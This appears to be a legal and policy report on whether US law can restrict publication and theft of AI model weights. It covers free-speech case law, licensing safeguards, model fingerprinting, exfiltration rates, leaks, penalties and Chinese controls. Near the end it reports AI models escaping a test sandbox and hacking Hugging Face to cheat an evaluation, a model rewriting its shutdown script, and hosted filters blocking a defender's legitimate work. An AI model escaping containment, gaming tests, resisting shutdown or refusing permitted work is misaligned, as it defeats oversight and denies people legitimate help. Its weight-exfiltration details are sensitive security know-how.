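| On something that is not speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose |
| On speech, but content-neutral | Intermediate | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary |
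| On speech because of its content | Strict | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| A court order against publishing, on national security grounds | Heavy presumption against the order | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm that is close to certain |

Mark and Scher treat the wording in the last row as the settled standard. It comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. Only one other justice joined that opinion, so a later court could adopt a weaker standard.

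### What courts have decided about code

The early cases concerned encryption, which the government then controlled as a weapon. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the engineer Philip Karn wanted to export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs, along with a floppy disk of the same code. The State Department required a licence for the disk but not for the book. A federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but still ruled for the government, because officials were controlling the disk for what a computer could do with it, not for the ideas in it. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

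The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, publish the source code of his encryption algorithm, Snuffle, or the paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech. In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed about the source code, on the narrower ground that cryptographers used it to express ideas precisely and check each other's work. The panel expressly declined to decide whether object code was also speech.

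Four months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules, which made the dispute moot. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Campaigners often reduce it to the slogan "code is speech", which goes well beyond what the judges decided.

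In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit came closer to the slogan "code is speech". Peter Junger, a professor, wanted to post encryption source code he had written to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The code's practical effects mattered only in deciding whether the government could justify its rule. The court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

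*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how limited that protection may be. Eric Corley had posted source and object code for a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both kinds of code can be speech when one programmer sends them to another, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the statute targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film. Mark and Scher also cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech. The court let the prosecution continue.

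### The Defense Distributed cases

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with 3D printers. It first fought a State Department order to take the files down. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the order while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech, and the two sides settled in 2018. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general then told the company to stop publishing to the state's residents, and the legislature made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that could program a printer to make a gun.

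Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that code is not automatically speech. Someone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The court will consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

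Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. The company had also argued that its files were speech because all information is speech. Krause replied that courts have declined to treat navigational charts as speech, even though charts convey information, because people rely on them as they would on a compass.

The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what each file did or which files the law covered, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that gun files fall outside the First Amendment, and a more detailed complaint might have succeeded under the same test.

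Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to adopt the approach in *Junger*. Its best argument is that judges should consider what code does only when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. Judges likewise treat threats and incitement as speech, despite the harm they cause, and then ask whether the government may punish them. The company also argues that the Third Circuit's new test makes people supply something like expert evidence before a case has properly begun. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida applied the same test in another case and refused temporary relief for similar reasons.

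The justices have shown some interest. New Jersey had waived its right to respond to the petition, but the Court asked for a response anyway, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

### Are weights speech?

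Rozenshtein argues that weights are generally not speech, because people use them to make a machine act, not to communicate with each other. An engineer can quickly understand the source code for a small model but can learn nothing by reading its weights. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not the weights.

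Mark and Scher reasonably compare weights to object code, but the comparison doesn't settle whether weights are protected speech. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it, though Mark and Scher write that the court declined to protect it. The Second Circuit later accepted that object code can be speech.

On the other side, an article in Lawfare argues from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media, that laws aimed at language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. The argument covers only language models and leaves out models built to play Go or predict how proteins fold, so it would help the owner of Model B much more than the university with Model C.

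In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a joint comment to the Commerce Department, signed by prominent legal scholars and computer scientists. It warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". A separate CDT comment (2024) advised the government to tailor any rules for open models to the First Amendment. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using such models.

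The strongest argument for protection may be that people need weights in order to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though ink is not itself speech. A ban on a language model's weights could similarly restrict what people write with the model. Rozenshtein accepts part of this, comparing such a ban to a ban on selling a video game, but replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That reply is good for casual users but weaker for people who need to alter a model, or whose hosted model the government can switch off, as it did in June 2026.

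Scientists can also argue that they learn from weights directly, as Cooper and colleagues did in their tests on books. Rozenshtein answers with the law professor Orin Kerr's point that handing over a new padlock is the best way to explain it, but this doesn't make the padlock speech. The objection works against a claim that all weights are speech, but less well under the Third Circuit's test, which depends on who sends the file to whom and why. A researcher who sends weights to a colleague to check a published result has a better free-speech claim than a company that ships the same file to customers as a product.

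Rozenshtein seems right that most distribution of weights is not speech. But Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect text that people produce with a language model, so a law about weights could still raise First Amendment problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Mark and Scher also advise policymakers to assume that courts will protect models strongly. This caution is sensible because if a court struck down a law that lacked such protections, developers could publish weights before Congress passed a replacement.

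### The *Freedman* safeguards

The protections that a system for licensing speech must include come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing procedure gave too little protection to speech. EAR licensing lacks most of the protections the Court required.

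| Safeguard | *Freedman* | EAR licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Officials have a short, fixed period to approve the film or go to court | Officials have 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, with pauses, and the President has no fixed deadline |
| Court review | A judge decides promptly | The applicant appeals within the Commerce Department and cannot use the ordinary route to court |
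| Burden | The censor must start the case and prove that the law does not protect the film | The applicant must ask for permission and persuade officials |

In an opinion it later withdrew, the Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case found that the encryption licensing rules failed largely for these reasons. An "is informed" letter is even further from meeting the *Freedman* standard, because it imposes a licence requirement immediately.

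The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets people comment on a proposed federal rule and ask a judge to set aside an arbitrary decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's work from both provisions, which creates the gap in court review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions that BIS had placed on it. The appeals court in Washington held that the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and could win only if officials had violated a clear and specific command in the export statute, which the court found they had not.

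Courts will still hear constitutional claims, because they don't read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress made that very clear. A developer could therefore sue under the First Amendment if BIS refused it a licence. But it would have to start the case itself, and it couldn't win just by showing that officials had weighed the evidence badly. A customer's lawsuit over the June 2026 order might have tested these limits, but the Commerce Department withdrew the order.

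The government could cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for events in a park didn't need the *Freedman* safeguards. Mark and Scher think a licence for AI models could qualify for the same treatment if it depended on safety tests for dangerous conduct. But they admit that tests for biological weapons advice would probably require examiners to judge the content of the model's answers, and a court might well call that content-based.

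Congress could remove most of the problem by writing the safeguards into a weights law. The law might give officials 60 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish unless the government had asked a judge for an order blocking release. The judge could hear secret evidence in private and briefly keep the weights offline while deciding. Automatic release after a missed deadline would be riskier for weights than for films because nobody can recall the file. The testing office would therefore need enough staff to finish on time. In one respect, the Atomic Energy Act is already closer to *Freedman* than the EAR are, because the Attorney General must persuade a judge to get an injunction.

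Mark and Scher see a greater problem with proposals to classify AI research, because they regard enforcing such a scheme as a classic prior restraint. The Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers even though they were already classified, so a secret label alone would not be enough to stop a publisher. The government would need hard evidence that publication would cause damage, and Mark and Scher think it had such evidence for the hydrogen bomb but not for AI research in general. Officials might find it easier to produce evidence about one tested model than about a whole field.

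### Clear rules and clear authority

A law can also fail because it is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it prohibits. Defense Distributed argued that the phrase "may be used to program" a printer was too vague, because a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. Krause disagreed because the statute named a kind of file and a specific function, and a jury could decide whether a file performed that function. A law about weights would probably be clear enough if it defined the models it covered by a count of training operations or a score on a published test. A ban on "dangerous" models would be too vague, and a ban on weights that "reveal" nuclear secrets would be doubtful if developers couldn't find out what the secrets were.

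Congress must also clearly authorise an agency to license weights. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now broadly license models. They reject the Defense Production Act as a basis for licensing because it helps the government secure supplies but doesn't let it keep products off the market. Export control is less certain, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the clear-authorisation rule to national security or foreign policy. Congress must also give the agency a principle to guide its decisions, but courts have rarely struck down a law for lacking one.

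### A ban on publishing Model C's weights

The university would have a better case than Defense Distributed if its complaint explained that other biologists would use the weights to check the paper's findings and compare the model with their own, which is communication between scientists. The government would reply that biologists use Model C as an instrument, much as pilots use a chart. A judge applying the Third Circuit's test could reasonably agree with either side.

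If the judge treated the weights as speech, the wording of the ban would matter a great deal. A ban on models trained on measurements of dangerous pathogens looks content-based because it singles out a subject. The government could more easily defend a ban on models with a tested ability to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, since that is closer to a rule about function, like the one in *Corley*. But the DVD program in *Corley* worked without anyone reading anything, while a person must read Model C's predictions, judge them and take them into a laboratory. Much of the danger therefore comes from the content of those predictions, so government lawyers should prepare for strict scrutiny.

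Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent helps the government less than they suggest, because it concerned help given directly to named organisations, and a university that posts model weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently.

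The government's chances would then depend on how narrow the ban was. A ban on all open biology models would probably fail strict scrutiny, but one limited to weights that were trained on unpublished measurements and had a specific harmful ability confirmed by testers might survive. The government's case would be stronger if the university could still publish its paper and training code and share the weights with vetted researchers. The best evidence would be a comparison with a version of the model trained without the sensitive data, which would show what the restriction was preventing. An "is informed" letter that arrived the night before the upload, with no test results, would be much harder to defend.

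Officials could avoid some of these problems by making secrecy a condition of the university's grant. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may set terms for a project it funds but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside that project. A grant condition could therefore cover Model C if federal money paid for it, but probably not a model the university built separately with its own funds.

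### A secrecy rule for Model B

Suppose the company behind Model B decides to publish its weights, and officials claim the weights are Restricted Data. The Supreme Court has let the government enforce secrecy agreements against people who sign them, as in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), which concerned a former CIA officer's book. That precedent would help officials control the laboratory staff who work on Model A, but not the company behind Model B, which has signed no such agreement and trained its model on public text.

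If the weights are speech, a born-secret rule is content-based because it applies according to the information's subject, and an injunction against publishing them would be a prior restraint. The government would have to show what the weights add to their public sources. It could cite the injunction in the *Progressive* case, but the judge there had found that the article contained concepts that were not public. If Model B only repeated what a physics student could find in a library, the government should lose. It would have a much stronger case if cleared testers had obtained from it an accurate weapon design that no public source contained.

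Even then, a rule that made the whole file secret would stop people from using the model to write essays or fix software. While Model B stays on the company's servers, the government could restrict far less speech by requiring a filter that blocks answers about weapons. Filters don't reliably keep working once weights are released, so officials could argue that only a ban would work for an open version. The company might reply that it could retrain the model without the relevant physics papers, and the judge would have to decide whether that would remove the danger.

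The government could also prosecute the company after it publishes the weights. This would avoid the heavy presumption against prior restraints, but prosecutors would still have to prove the state of mind that the Atomic Energy Act requires. By the time of the trial, anyone who wanted the weights would have had months to download them.

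## Detection, proof and punishment

Most cases over controlled weights would probably fail well before a trial. Officials would have to learn that the weights exist, recognise a copy, prove what it contains or can do, and find out who moved it. That person would also have to be somewhere American law can reach.

### Learning that the weights exist

Officials would know about Model A from the start, because a government laboratory made it on government machines, and about Model B, because its developer advertises it. Model C would be hard to detect because a small biology model produces almost no outward signs.

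Like the plants that produce plutonium or enriched uranium, the biggest AI training runs are hard to hide. But the 3-billion-weight protein model in the earlier table needed only 1.8 × 10^22 operations. A cluster of 64 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would finish that in about eight days, and the job would look like any other booking on a university's computing schedule.

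Officials are more likely to learn of such a model from a grant application, a select-agent registration, a licence request or a worried colleague. All of these depend on the developer dealing with the government or employing someone who will report it. None of these sources would reveal a private group that had quietly copied the university's measurements.

### Recognising a copy

The simplest way to identify a file is by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. So does storing the weights at lower precision, which people routinely do to run a model on cheaper machines. A hash can therefore identify a reposted copy of the original file, but not one that someone has altered even slightly.

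Comparing the weights directly works much better. Training starts from random values, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this difference. The test correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models. An owner can disguise a model by reordering its internal units, which doesn't change its answers. A second test in the paper is designed to handle such disguises, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

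If the suspect model sits on someone else's server, investigators can compare only its answers with those of the original. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights. Their method found 80 to 90 per cent of the models derived from another model, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived.

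Those rates are good enough to start an investigation but would be much less useful in a wide search. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivatives. Investigators might screen 200,000 models for 50 descendants of a stolen one. A test that finds 85 per cent of the descendants and wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand would flag about 42 real descendants and 200 unrelated models.

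Training records can make the evidence far stronger. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so a derived model carries a faint trace of the order of its parent's training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for that trace in more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of research models. In all but six, a match that close would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. A developer can use this method only if it shuffled its data at random and kept a record of the order. Keeping the record takes almost no effort, but the order can't be reconstructed later.

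Distillation is harder to trace. A student model that learned from Model A's answers may have started from its own random values, so comparing weights would show no relation. Its answers might still resemble Model A's, but so could those of a model trained independently on the same public text.

### Proving what a model learned

A match shows where a model came from, but prosecutors may also have to show what it contains. Someone who took Model A and trained it further could argue that it no longer held the secret facts. The government would then need testers with security clearances to extract those facts, and a way to describe the result in court. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If no summary is good enough, the government may have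 to choose between revealing the secret and losing the charge.

Without the developer's records, it is very hard to prove that a model was trained on a particular document. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods of telling training text from other text, and in most settings they barely beat guessing. It is better evidence if the model reproduces long passages of the document word for word, but a model trained on a table of protein measurements may never do this. The best proof would usually be the developer's own data lists, logs and saved intermediate versions of the model, but a developer who expects an investigation can delete them.

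Proving what a model can do is easier, because testers can repeat the test in front of the other side's experts. That proof helps the government only if the law defines a controlled item by what it can do, and the export entries for pathogens do not.

### How quickly a file can leave

Suppose Model A is 130 gigabytes, like the 70-billion-weight model in Carlson's presentation, and someone copies it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

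- Eight bits make a byte, so 130 gigabytes is 1,040 gigabits.
- 1,040 ÷ 10 = 104 seconds.

The Chinese company MiniMax announced a far larger model, M4, in December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to 郑 (2026) in *AI周报|DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*. At two bytes per parameter, M4 would take up about 5,480 gigabytes, and the same connection would carry it in 73 minutes.

A laboratory can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves its machines. The security conditions in the 2025 weights rule addressed any interface fast enough to extract a model within six months. Staying under that speed means a limit of about 66 kilobits per second for Model A, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem, and about 2.8 megabits per second for M4. 郑 reports that one DeepSeek model generates about 138 tokens per second for a single user, or about 4.4 kilobits per second of plain text. At that rate, the limit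 would let Model A answer some 15 people at once and M4 more than 600. Throttling is practical for very large models but close to useless for Model C, which is 6 gigabytes and could be carried out on a phone.

### Theft and leaks

The Manhattan Project tried to protect its secrets in a closed town, where residents could not discuss their work with outsiders. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000, all subject to FBI checks. Soviet spies still obtained some of its secrets. A stolen weights file is ready to use, whereas a bomb must still be built from a stolen drawing.

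AI Frontiers describes a scale of five security levels developed by researchers at RAND, a think tank. The first protects against amateurs, and the fifth against state organisations with upwards of 1,000 people, which might recruit staff, tamper with hardware or infer secrets from a building's power use. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said there was no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Nevo also thought that the strictest rules need to cover only small groups, because most laboratory staff never have to read the full weights. That makes the fifth level more plausible than Los Alamos-style secrecy across a whole laboratory, but the internet connection that companies need to serve customers could still expose the weights.

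The best-documented losses so far involved people who had permission to use the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the customer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the copy was watermarked. If a developer gives each recipient a slightly different copy, it can trace a leaked file to the organisation that lost it, but not to the employee responsible. A recipient with two different copies could also compare them to find the mark.

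Access logs can narrow the search further if someone reads them in time. Over about a year, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google found the uploads after learning that Ding had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors had a named suspect, complete company logs and a defendant living in California, but they may not have all three in the next case.

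After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive actions, AI Frontiers reports. A similar rule would make Ding's method harder to use, at least on model weights.

The intruder may also be software. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their restricted environment and then hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Their target was test answers, not weights. But export and disclosure laws assume that a person decided to act, so a prosecutor who had to prove a wilful export would have a weak case if an AI agent had moved model weights on its own.

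### Penalties and the people who impose them

Under the Export Control Reform Act, someone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, and can bar a person from exporting. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Open-weight downloads are free, so twice the transaction value may well be zero. The Atomic Energy Act carries heavier penalties, up to life imprisonment, but they require proof of the defendant's state of mind.

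A court sentenced John Reece Roth, the Tennessee professor in the drone case, to four years in prison in 2009 for sharing information. The university's export control officer had warned Roth, which made it much easier to prove that the violations were wilful. Most cases end in lighter penalties. In 2014 the equipment maker Intevac agreed to pay $115,000 after it let a Russian employee in California see controlled technology. Princeton University agreed to pay $54,000 in 2021 for sending pathogen strains and genetic material abroad without licences. The Princeton case is probably the closest guide to how BIS would treat a university that was careless with Model C, although Princeton had shipped physical samples that anyone could identify.

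Large penalties fall on companies with a lot to lose in the United States. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. There appears to be no comparable case over model weights.

BIS has limited means to find one. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2024, and its several hundred staff also have to watch trade in chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. Few of them could run the fingerprint tests described above, though the agency could hire people who can.

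Someone in Shenzhen who downloads a stolen model has little to fear from any of this. The US government can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may export to it. Uren reports that when officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and such listings would be "on the table". A listing can hurt the company's chip supply, but it doesn't remove the model from anyone's computer.

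### What remains after publication

Meta asked websites to take Llama down after the 2023 leak, but people kept sharing it directly between their own machines. A recall order works for cars because the maker knows who bought them and owners want the repair. People who download weights usually leave no useful address, their copies work without any connection to the developer, and those with bad intentions have good reason to keep them. Reddie says the 2025 entry on the export control list excluded open-weight models because nobody can practically contain them once they are released.

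Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For model weights, these would be the few organisations that most users depend on, starting with the developer. A decision before release is the only control that covers every copy, but American policy has largely left that decision unregulated for open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* blames this on an industry campaign that began as a defence against bans on Chinese models. It calls such bans a terrible idea, but says that this is no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. That seems right, because testing a model before release doesn't commit anyone to banning it.

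In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended evaluating the whole chain from developers through hosting platforms to particular business uses. A hosting platform can remove a file and block exact copies by their hashes, and fingerprints would let it look for altered versions too. It would still face the false alarms in the 200,000-model example, and determined users would move elsewhere.

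Computing providers have more control over the use of large models than of small ones. Hardly anyone could run M4 at home, so most people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent machines from a company that can check customers and cut them off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise recommends that policymakers drop export controls that don't work and focus on the firms that provide access to models. Model C, a 6-gigabyte biology model, runs on a gaming computer, so the decision whether to release it is nearly the only point of control. That decision may fall to a doctoral student working to a conference deadline.

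### Foreign models and China's controls

Enforcement can work perfectly and still achieve little if an equally good model is available from abroad. The day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, interpret the release as a deliberate answer to the order. They add that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen, and that a commercial AI model, unlike enriched uranium, cannot be physically contained. Foreign substitutes are a weaker objection to restricting Model C, because its measurements may be unique.

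On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with some technologies related to pathogens, to the country's export control list. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

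The effect of China's revised technology export catalogue on open weights looks small. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a ban on exporting technology for AI-driven malicious code and a licence requirement for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences. Installing a restricted model on servers overseas would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or programming interface would not. Chinese officials thus drew the line roughly where BIS had drawn it before June 2026.

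*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-affiliated account's announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.3 also drew attention that week.

DeepSeek may turn out to be stricter than its government. On 3 December it published a 12-page policy stating that approval to host a model does not count as approval to release its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that before publishing a model, DeepSeek would test it without the filters that protect its hosted service. The tests cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek would then place the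 model in one of three tiers for each of these risks.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading models | Further analysis against defined red lines |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | Analysis showing an ample, documented safety margin |

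At DeepSeek, an ethics committee must approve open release at L2 and above. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee's members come mainly from the company's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary.

Testing without filters is the right choice, because people who download the weights don't get the filters. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. The tiers are less reassuring because they measure a model against its competitors, so the L1 tier widens each time a rival publishes something more dangerous. This has some logic, since a model weaker than one already online adds little risk, but companies could all follow the rule and still reach a very dangerous level together.

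观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. It is unclear whether the company withdrew the policy or only took down the page.

### The cost of restricting too much

Officials are tempted to restrict more than they need to at every uncertain step described above, because a file that stays secret can't embarrass them. The Information Security Oversight Office estimated that protecting classified information cost the government and its contractors about $18 billion in 2017. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information was over-classified. Her figure was an impression, and halving the number of secrets would not halve the cost, since the rest would still need the same guards and safes. Even so, a tenth of the $18 billion would cover BIS's budget several times over.

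For AI, the greater harm may come from keeping useful models away from people who defend against attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, instead of the days it would normally have needed. The developers had added the filters without any law requiring them, but a law that kept capable weights off private machines would also have prevented Hugging Face from running GLM 5.2 itself.

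Export rules can hold up biological safety tests in a similar way, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn.

Controls that sort people by nationality may well also exclude staff who could run the tests that identify a stolen copy. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but the controls could still exclude the rest.
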